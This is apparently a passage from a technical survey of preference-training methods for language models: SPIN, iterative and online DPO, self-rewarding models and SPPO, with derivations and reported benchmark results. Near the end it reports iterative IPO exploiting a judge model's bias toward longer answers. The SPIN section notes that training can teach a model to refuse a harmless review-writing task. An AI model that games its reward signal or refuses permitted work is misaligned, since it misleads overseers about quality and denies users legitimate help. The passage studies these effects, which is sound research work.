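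Researchers also disagree about whether to keep easy or difficult pairs. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which trains models to read charts, discards pairs whose charts look too similar, on the expectation that the hardest examples would harm DPO. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues that large gaps make training converge faster, provided that the rewards and the policy's probabilities agree. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first uses clear contrasts to teach a model to choose a reasoning strategy, then concentrates on narrow gaps to improve how the model carries out that strategy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours difficult pairs, identified by a small gap in the policy's implicit reward.

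Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "difficult". If two answers' reward-model scores differ by only 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the lower-scored answer a 45% chance of being preferred, so the label is barely better than a guess. A small gap in the implicit reward means the policy has not yet learned to separate the two answers, but the label may still be clear. A pair with a large reward-model gap and a small implicit gap is difficult for the policy but has a reliable label, so it is a good candidate for training.

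Threshold experiments are also hard to interpret because a stricter threshold leaves less data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum score difference from one to five reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. It also changed the share of preferred answers that came from a stronger teacher model. A change in performance could therefore come from the score difference, the amount of data or the source of the preferred answers.

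Careful selection may add little when the pairs come from the model's own samples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with active selection, which chooses pairs before they are labeled. The active method picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs with a large implicit reward gap. In DPO runs that kept sampling new answers from the policy, it did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each update took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in benchmark scores. With one safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. This benefit was much smaller for the stronger models tested, and the study covered only one selection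 method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

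## Training against the model's own earlier answers

RSO and the methods that followed it need a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons. Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs neither. Its preferred answers come from the SFT dataset, which already has a good answer for every prompt, and its rejected answers come from the model itself. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

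In each iteration, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt in the SFT dataset. A copy of the model then trains on pairs that mark the recorded answer $y$ as preferred and $y'$ as rejected. The trained copy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the rejected answers for the next iteration. The recorded answers stay the same, but the rejected ones should become harder to distinguish from them. In principle, replacing the rejected answers each iteration keeps the pairs from going out of date as they do in ordinary DPO.

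One prompt in the paper asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The recorded answer begins with a disclaimer about current data, then says buses have historically been the most popular choice. The SFT model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect it made up. After one iteration, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. Pairing this new answer with the recorded one would contrast two cautious replies, which differ less than a cautious reply and one with suspect statistics.

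### The two-player game

Chen and colleagues derive SPIN's loss from a game between two versions of the same model. The "main player" is a scoring function $f(x,y)$ that should give recorded answers higher scores than generated ones. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a decreasing convex function. They use the logistic loss, $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$. A linear loss would also reward a larger gap, but it has no lower limit, so continued training would push the scores of generated answers towards minus infinity.

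The "opponent" is the model that will write the next set of answers. Its objective is to score well under $f$ while staying close to the previous model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

This is RLHF's objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so the solution has the form we derived for DPO: $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\beta}$. For an arbitrary $f$, no setting of the model's weights may be able to produce that distribution. SPIN avoids the difficulty by considering only scoring functions of the form $f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$. For these, the opponent's best policy is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, and the game reduces to a single loss:

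$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With the logistic loss, this is DPO's loss, with $y$ as the preferred answer, $y'$ as the rejected answer and $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

A DPO label records which answer somebody preferred, but a SPIN label records only which answer came from the dataset, so a generated answer is labeled as rejected even when it is better than the dataset's answer. The source of the pairs also matters more in SPIN than in DPO, because SPIN's optimum depends on how often each answer appears in the dataset and how often the model generates it.

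### Where repeated updates lead

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The SFT data contain A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the current model writes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. A recorded A then faces a generated B in 48% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.6$), and a recorded B faces a generated A in 8% ($0.2 \times 0.4$). In the remaining 44%, both answers are the same and the pair has no effect on training. When the answers differ, A wins six times as often as B, and the logistic loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of those odds:

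$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_t(A)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(B)}{\pi_t(B)}\right) = \log 6.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the update multiplies the model's odds of writing A by 6, from 2:3 to 4:1. This raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.80, so one iteration reproduces the data. At $\beta = 2$, the update multiplies the odds by only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, which raises A's probability to 0.62. It reaches 0.72 after the second iteration and 0.76 after the third.

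Chen and colleagues prove the general version for any number of answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Answers that are more common in the data than in the model's output gain probability relative to answers that the model overproduces. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, averaged over the full distributions, and that the model can represent the distribution on the right-hand side. Neither holds in practice. A typical SFT dataset has one recorded answer per prompt, and the loss treats that answer as preferred to every different answer the model generates. Minimizing the loss exactly on such a dataset would push the gap to infinity, as in DPO when preferences are unanimous.

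Another theorem in the paper shows that the data distribution is a stopping point, meaning that once the model matches it, no other policy has a lower loss. If the model doesn't match it, the loss can still fall for some value of $\beta$. The theorem doesn't prove that the iterations reach the stopping point, and for small $\beta$ exact updates would move away from it. In the two-answer example, each update multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the data's by $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ the difference halves, but below $\beta = 0.5$ it grows in magnitude and the model swings from one side of the target to the other.

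The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ for the first three iterations. At that value, an exact update in the example would multiply A's odds by $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, and the next update would give nearly all the probability to B. The actual runs showed no such swings, presumably because two passes through the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. For the fourth and last iteration, Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5, where even an exact update closes only a fifth of the remaining distance. The formula describes the direction of SPIN's updates well, but their size depends as much on the length of training as on $\beta$.

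### Results on Zephyr

The main experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set and ran four iterations. From the second onwards, each iteration also reused the previous one's pairs, bringing its total to 100,000. Generation and training took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with generation taking less than six of those hours.

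They measured the results on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and resistance to common misconceptions. The average rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, which added 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in turn. More than three quarters of the total gain came from two benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about a point. On MT-Bench, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three iterations, a large gain for that benchmark.

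Another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23. The recorded answers came from the same dataset, so the gain in this experiment seems to come from contrasting them with the model's own answers rather than from more training on good answers.

The paper also tests whether longer training on the first iteration's pairs could replace generating new answers. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further epochs never matched the second iteration's scores. But the second iteration also changed the reference model and doubled the number of pairs, so the result can't be credited to the new rejected answers alone. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a related loss and the same number of pairs in every iteration. Longer training on old answers again fell short of a second iteration, although the second iteration still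 changed the reference model.

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a DPO model that Hugging Face had trained from the same SFT checkpoint on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. The DPO model averaged 61.31 on the leaderboard. SPIN reached 60.80 after one iteration and 62.12 after two, without any preference labels. The leaderboard consists largely of exam-style questions, whereas the preference pairs concern the quality of chat answers, so DPO's extra data may help more on other tests. Training SPIN's final model with DPO on the same pairs raised its average to 64.05 and its TruthfulQA score by about five points.

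### Later tests over more iterations

SPIN's gains have been smaller and less steady in other researchers' experiments. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran five iterations from the base version of Mistral 7B, without the SFT stage that SPIN is meant to follow. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran five iterations from the original Zephyr SFT model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, ran three iterations on two Qwen3 models and an instruction-following Mistral model, and averaged the results over five random seeds. All three studies used 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k.

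The table shows SPIN's average benchmark score in each experiment. The sets of benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, 6 benchmarks | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, 10 benchmarks | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
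| Wang, Chen and colleagues, Mistral 7B base, 10 benchmarks | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, 4 benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, Mistral 7B, 4 benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | – | – |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, 4 benchmarks | 72.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | – | – |

SPIN didn't collapse in any of these runs. In the two longest, the average score peaked at the third iteration and then fell by less than a point. Individual benchmarks moved more. For example, the base Mistral model's GSM8K score dropped from 40.26 to 34.87 between the third and fourth iterations. Performance did decline on some tasks, but the usual term in this literature, "instability", suggests a larger decline than the averages show.

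A more serious problem for SPIN is that ordinary SFT did about as well in the later tests. In the experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the average after three iterations of SPIN was within 0.2 points of SFT's on all three models. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr averaged 40.65 after two epochs of SFT on 50,000 examples and 39.84 after two iterations of SPIN. With all 200,000 examples, SFT reached 42.01, which was higher than SPIN's average at any iteration.

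This contradicts the original finding that further SFT on UltraChat did not improve Zephyr. The disagreement is largest on GSM8K, where extra SFT lowered the score from 26.76 to 25.85 in the original experiment and raised it from 25.85 to 42.25 in the later one. Different training settings could explain the gap, but SPIN's advantage over well-tuned SFT remains doubtful until someone resolves the disagreement.

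### Two explanations for the fading signal

Both groups led by Wang argue that the gains fade because the model's answers approach the recorded ones, so training no longer has a clear direction and the model can drift. If a generated answer is identical to the recorded one, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel, so the loss is constant and any policy minimises it.

The argument is correct for a pair of identical answers, but the loss can still guide the model when its answers and the data merely have the same distribution. Suppose the model in the earlier example has reached 80% A and 20% B. Then 32% of pairs still contain two different answers, and A is the chosen answer in half of them. Raising A's probability reduces the loss on those pairs but increases it by more on the pairs where A is rejected, so the average loss is lowest at the current policy. With a finite sample, however, the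 two kinds of pairs won't balance exactly, and the model may drift by fitting the noise.

Generated answers rarely match the reference answers word for word in long chat data, but they often do in tasks with short outputs. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to writing spreadsheet formulas. At the start, 71.4% of the generated formulas in its training data exactly matched the correct ones, and the share later rose to 76.1%. A matching pair provides no gradient under SPIN's loss. Gains on this task diminished after three or four iterations, which fits well with more pairs providing no gradient.

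In chat training, the evidence points to nearly the opposite problem, that the rejected answers may stay too easy to recognise. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradient fell from around $10^4$ early in training to around $10^{-4}$. This suggests that the model already separates almost every pair by a wide margin. If it could no longer tell chosen answers from rejected ones, each pair would keep a weight near one half and its gradient would stay large.

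Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, observed a similar stagnation in Zephyr. After the first iteration, the log-probabilities of its generated answers hardly changed and remained far from those of the recorded answers. SPIN's design requires the rejected answers to become steadily harder, and these did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that the large initial gap in log-probability leaves too little loss to drive learning. But SPIN's loss measures changes from the previous model, and those changes are zero for every pair at the start of an iteration. Every pair therefore starts with a training signal, although the signal from easy pairs can run out during the iteration.

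The preferred answers can lose probability in SPIN, as in DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the recorded answers fell during the first iteration, and the gap widened only because the reward of the generated answers fell faster. A model trained this way becomes less likely to write its old answers but no more likely to write the recorded ones, which may be why its new answers don't move much closer to the data.

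### Proposed repairs

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), an early proposal, adds a second KL penalty that limits how far the policy can drift from the original base model over successive iterations. This is equivalent to using a weighted geometric mixture of the previous model and the base model as the reference model.

SPACE, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues propose, replaces the difference between the two log-ratios with a separate term for each:

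$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the standard setting, with equal numbers of recorded and generated answers. The loss comes from noise contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by classifying real samples against artificial ones. The first term rewards raising the recorded answer's probability. If the two answers are identical, the terms pull in opposite directions and balance at the current probability, so the loss still favours the current policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is the data distribution, but under exact optimisation SPIN has the same optimum at $\beta = 1$. Any advantage must therefore come from how the two losses behave when training is imperfect.

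On the base Mistral model, SPACE improved in every iteration and finished at 52.43, compared with 48.57 for SPIN. Much of the lead came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of instruction following, where SPACE was more than 10 points ahead. On the four benchmarks that Li, Zhang and colleagues also used, its lead was only about 1.1 points. In their own experiments, the lead was 0.3 to 0.9 points after three iterations, so the two sets of results are roughly consistent.

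T-SPIN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues, adds a third answer $y_0$, which the original model wrote before self-play began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + w\,\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 0.1$ by default. The second term favours the latest generated answer over the original one, and it continues to provide a signal after the latest answer has caught up with the recorded one. The loss also drops the reference model. Under SPIN, nearly half of the training samples had a higher implicit reward but a lower log-probability, because the reward measures how much a probability has changed and not how high it is. T-SPIN scores answers by the log-probability that governs generation.

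T-SPIN's average on Zephyr rose to 43.47 after five iterations, compared with 40.62 for SPIN. Without the second term, T-SPIN reached 41.79, and its average did not fall after the third iteration. Removing the reference model therefore seems to account for part of the gain, and a loss based only on the gap between current answers does not always cause a decline. The second term relies on each generation of answers being better than the first, which may not hold when a run goes badly.

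Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics. In this method, one component learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner adjusts until the two look alike. They argue that SPIN's weakness is that its implicit rewards have no upper or lower limit. Their method, SPIF, uses a squared error to pull the reward of recorded answers towards a fixed positive target and that of generated answers towards a fixed negative one. IPO similarly gives DPO's reward gap a finite target. SPIF's fixed targets kept the gradient's size between about 10 and 100. After three iterations, SPIF's average beat SFT's by 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.2 on Mistral 7B and 0.7 on Qwen3-14B.

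The accompanying convergence proof supports SPIN less strongly than these results do. It covers a linear version of the loss instead of SPIN's logistic one, and it applies to the average of the policies from all iterations, while developers use only the final one.

### A ceiling set by the recorded answers

A better loss can bring the model's answers closer to the recorded ones, but it does not train the model to surpass them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* calls the result of SPIN a "demonstration-level policy", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance.

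The paper also describes the recorded answers as human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. This doesn't affect the theorems, which apply to any target distribution, but it means the experiments show a 7-billion-parameter model learning to imitate a stronger commercial model's answers more closely. That result is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that self-play can turn a weak model into a strong one without help from a more advanced model.

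The fixed target can do harm once some of the model's answers are better than the recorded ones. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare Zephyr's answers with UltraChat's after each SPIN iteration, and it rated about 30% of Zephyr's answers as equal or better. SPIN still treats these as rejected answers. In one example, the prompt asks for a review of a newly bought item of clothing. The recorded answer is a one-line refusal to buy or review clothes, while Zephyr wrote a detailed review of an imaginary blouse. Training on this pair teaches the model to refuse a harmless writing task. Similar caution improved the answer in the Southampton example, where the prompt asked for facts.

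Yang and colleagues propose having a stronger model score both answers before each iteration and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. They also add trainable noise to the reference model's predictions for rejected answers, which is meant to shrink the gap between the two answers and prevent stagnation. With both changes, their Zephyr model's win rate against the baseline, as judged by GPT-4, was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Relabelling lets the target improve along with the model, but it requires an outside judge, which SPIN was designed to avoid. Self-rewarding models judge their own answers instead.

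## Repeating DPO on newly generated and newly judged answers

Unlike SPIN, iterative DPO takes both answers in each pair from the model and has a judge decide which is better. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every prompt, the judge scores them, a selection rule turns them into pairs, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO. The trained model then writes the answers for the next round, whereas RSO stops after one round.

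Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places it between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but not the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. Frequent judging is expensive, as Pan and colleagues point out, so many developers instead generate a large batch of answers between training runs.

### Choices in each round

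Three early papers developed the main versions. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a separate reward model as the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model judge its own answers. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept a separate judge but replaced DPO's loss with one derived from a game.

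| | Xu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Separate reward model | The model itself | Separate preference model |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers in each pair | Best and worst | Best and worst | Best and worst |
| Each round starts from | The SFT model | The previous round's model | The previous round's model |
| Pairs used | Old and new | New only | New only |
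| Rounds of preference training | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Developers must also choose a reference model for each round. Suppose the judge gives an answer the same reward in every round and training always reaches the exact optimum. If the reference model stays fixed at the starting model $\pi_0$, every round has the same optimum, and repetition only brings the policy closer to it. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the rewards accumulate, and after $T$ rounds the policy is

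$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ then lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$. Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point, but it also weakens the protection the KL penalty was meant to give.

### Iterative DPO with a reward model

Xu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The first round was ordinary DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, $D_{\text{human}}$. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, and AlpacaFarm's reward model picked the best and worst, which gave a second set of pairs, $D_1$. The second round went back to the SFT model and trained on both sets:

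$$\pi_2 = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi;\; D_{\text{human}} \cup D_1\big).$$

A language model compared the answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. The SFT model won 36.7% of comparisons. DPO raised this to 50.2% after the first round and 53.6% after the second, averaged over three runs. But the second round used up to three times as many prompts, so the extra 3.4 points may come partly from more data.

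The paper's main subject is a different loss, Pairwise Cringe. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and, for each token of the rejected answer, favours an alternative drawn from the model's five most likely predictions. A factor similar to the one in DPO's gradient reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates well. Training with this loss gave 52.0% after one round and 54.7% after two. Switching from DPO to the new loss added 1.8 points in the first round, less than a second round of DPO added.

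### Self-rewarding models

A frozen reward model may limit how far the policy can improve. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve with the policy, so they used one model for both. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains an answer, followed by a short justification and a score out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. An earlier SFT model wrote these evaluations, and they kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

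The resulting model, $M_1$, generated four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless they tied. Training $M_1$ with DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced $M_2$, and training $M_2$ on 6,942 pairs of its own produced $M_3$. The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment tests only two rounds of self-rewarding.

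| Measure | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not corrected for length | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

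The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long. AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate is so sensitive to length that we can't tell from these figures whether the answers got better or just longer. The MT-Bench gain and a small human evaluation suggest some real improvement, though the raters were the paper's own authors. They compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

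The evidence that the judge improved itself is also limited. The SFT model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time before it was trained on the judging examples. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added three more, so most of the improvement came from human rankings. The wording of the judging prompt had an even larger effect. With a different five-point scale, the SFT model's agreement was only 26.6%, probably in part because tied scores counted as errors.

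The process also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training. Claude 2's comparisons may have prevented some of the deterioration that would occur if a model relied only on its own judgements.

### Preference as a game

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. A reward for each answer would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) doesn't assign a reward to each answer and instead treats preference as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer to the opponent's. SPPO aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.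 In the example, this policy chooses each answer a third of the time.

To approach the equilibrium, SPPO changes each answer's probability according to how often it beats the current policy's answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

(The original paper writes $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.) This is the RLHF solution with the latest model as the reference and the win rate as the reward. The reward changes between rounds because the opponent changes.

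Suppose the current policy chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 42% and C wins 58%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the update moves the probabilities to about 53%, 8% and 39%. C gains because it beats A, which is common. Once C is common enough, B starts to gain because it beats C, so the policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling on it. Wu and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the average of the policies from all rounds, but their experiments evaluate each round's policy separately.

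Training approximates the update with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The estimate $\hat P$ is the answer's average win rate over the five samples. An answer should gain probability if it wins more than half of its comparisons and lose probability if it wins less than half. IPO also uses a squared error, but it sets a target only for the difference between two answers. SPPO gives each answer its own target, so the preferred answer can't meet its target by losing less probability than the rejected one.

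The experiments differ greatly from this theory. Wu and colleagues set $1/\beta$ to 1,000, so an answer with a win rate of 80% should gain 300 in log-probability. An answer whose log-probability starts at $-200$ can gain at most 200, because a probability can't exceed 1. The term $-\frac{1}{2}$ also replaces an exact normalising constant and is correct only if all answers have equal win rates. Otherwise the targets add up to a total probability above 1. As with SPIN, the loss determines the direction in which the model moves, and the learning rate and length of training largely determine how far.

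Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, each on about 20,000 new prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran iterative DPO and IPO in the same way. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths in characters.

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length, start to round 3 |
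|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 1,676 to 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 1,676 to 2,760 |
| SPPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 1,676 to 2,163 |
| SPPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 1,899 to 2,066 |

The three losses performed similarly in the first round, and SPPO took the lead by continuing to improve in later rounds. The size of its lead depends on which DPO run it is compared with. The company Snorkel had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, using the same prompts and judge, and its model scored 26.4%. SPPO is 2.1 points ahead of that model, but 6.2 points ahead of the DPO run in the table. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3% and Snorkel's model 20.7%, and on MT-Bench they scored 7.59 and 7.58.

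The game itself may contribute little to these results. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the two answers in each pair, the third round still reached 28.3%, and the answers were shorter. The loss is then close to a pairwise loss with a separate target for each answer, and those targets may explain SPPO's steadier gains better than its handling of circular preferences does.

### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

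Unlike training on a fixed dataset, new rounds of sampling can add answers that the starting model rarely writes and that RSO's single round would usually miss. If training on similar answers makes a one-in-1,000 answer ten times as likely, the chance that a batch of 64 samples misses it falls from 94% to 53%.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether fresh answers help when online and offline training start from the same preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs with IPO's loss. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to judge new answers at every step of training the policy, again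 with IPO's loss.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The offline results pooled several hyperparameter settings while the online runs used one, so extra tuning doesn't explain the gap. However, Tang and colleagues did not equalise computation between the two methods, so extra computation might explain it.

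To find the cause, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it trained on the same pairs as the online policy. Offline training on better answers, with both answers in every pair taken from the final online policy, improved only slightly on the SFT model. It worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts. A pair seems most useful when it contains an answer that the model might write at that point in training. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers from a slightly older model are good enough and that developers can work in rounds.

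The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. A low preference loss on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also notes that, in theory, a fall in DPO's loss need not raise the expected reward. Using larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

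How much new answers help depends on how often the model already writes the best ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained models with artificial rewards based on answer length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model seldom wrote, fresher samples made training faster and more effective. When it favoured answers of typical length, fresher samples made little difference. These tests used PPO and related methods instead of DPO, but the reasoning carries over because a model that already writes good answers frequently has less to discover.

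In image generation, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with online and offline DPO and measured each version's win rate against the original model. Online DPO had the higher win rate on all five metrics, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The two runs trained on different images, so the result supports using the model's own samples but does not isolate the effect of their freshness, as Tang and colleagues' experiment did.

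### Errors that grow over rounds

A judge's mistakes accumulate over rounds, just as its correct judgements do. If it overrates a certain kind of answer by 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the error makes such answers 2.7 times as likely, relative to others, after one round. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the factor is 20 after three rounds. The judge may also become less accurate as the policy changes. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model's accuracy fell during online training because the policy's answers looked less and less like the data the preference model was trained on.

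This can mislead developers. With iterative IPO, a developer who relied on PairRM, the training judge, would have seen improvement in every round. By the third round, PairRM scored IPO's answers above SPPO's, but IPO was 8.5 points behind SPPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure. IPO's answers were 28% longer, and Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

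*TPMM-DPO* (2026) measured a sharper decline. Iterative DPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. With the average of the models from earlier rounds as the reference, the third round reached 31.6%. An average with weights learned during the process raised it to 38.8%. *RSPO* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for SPPO, which is to add a penalty for moving away from the original SFT model. It argues that PairRM is too small to be reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

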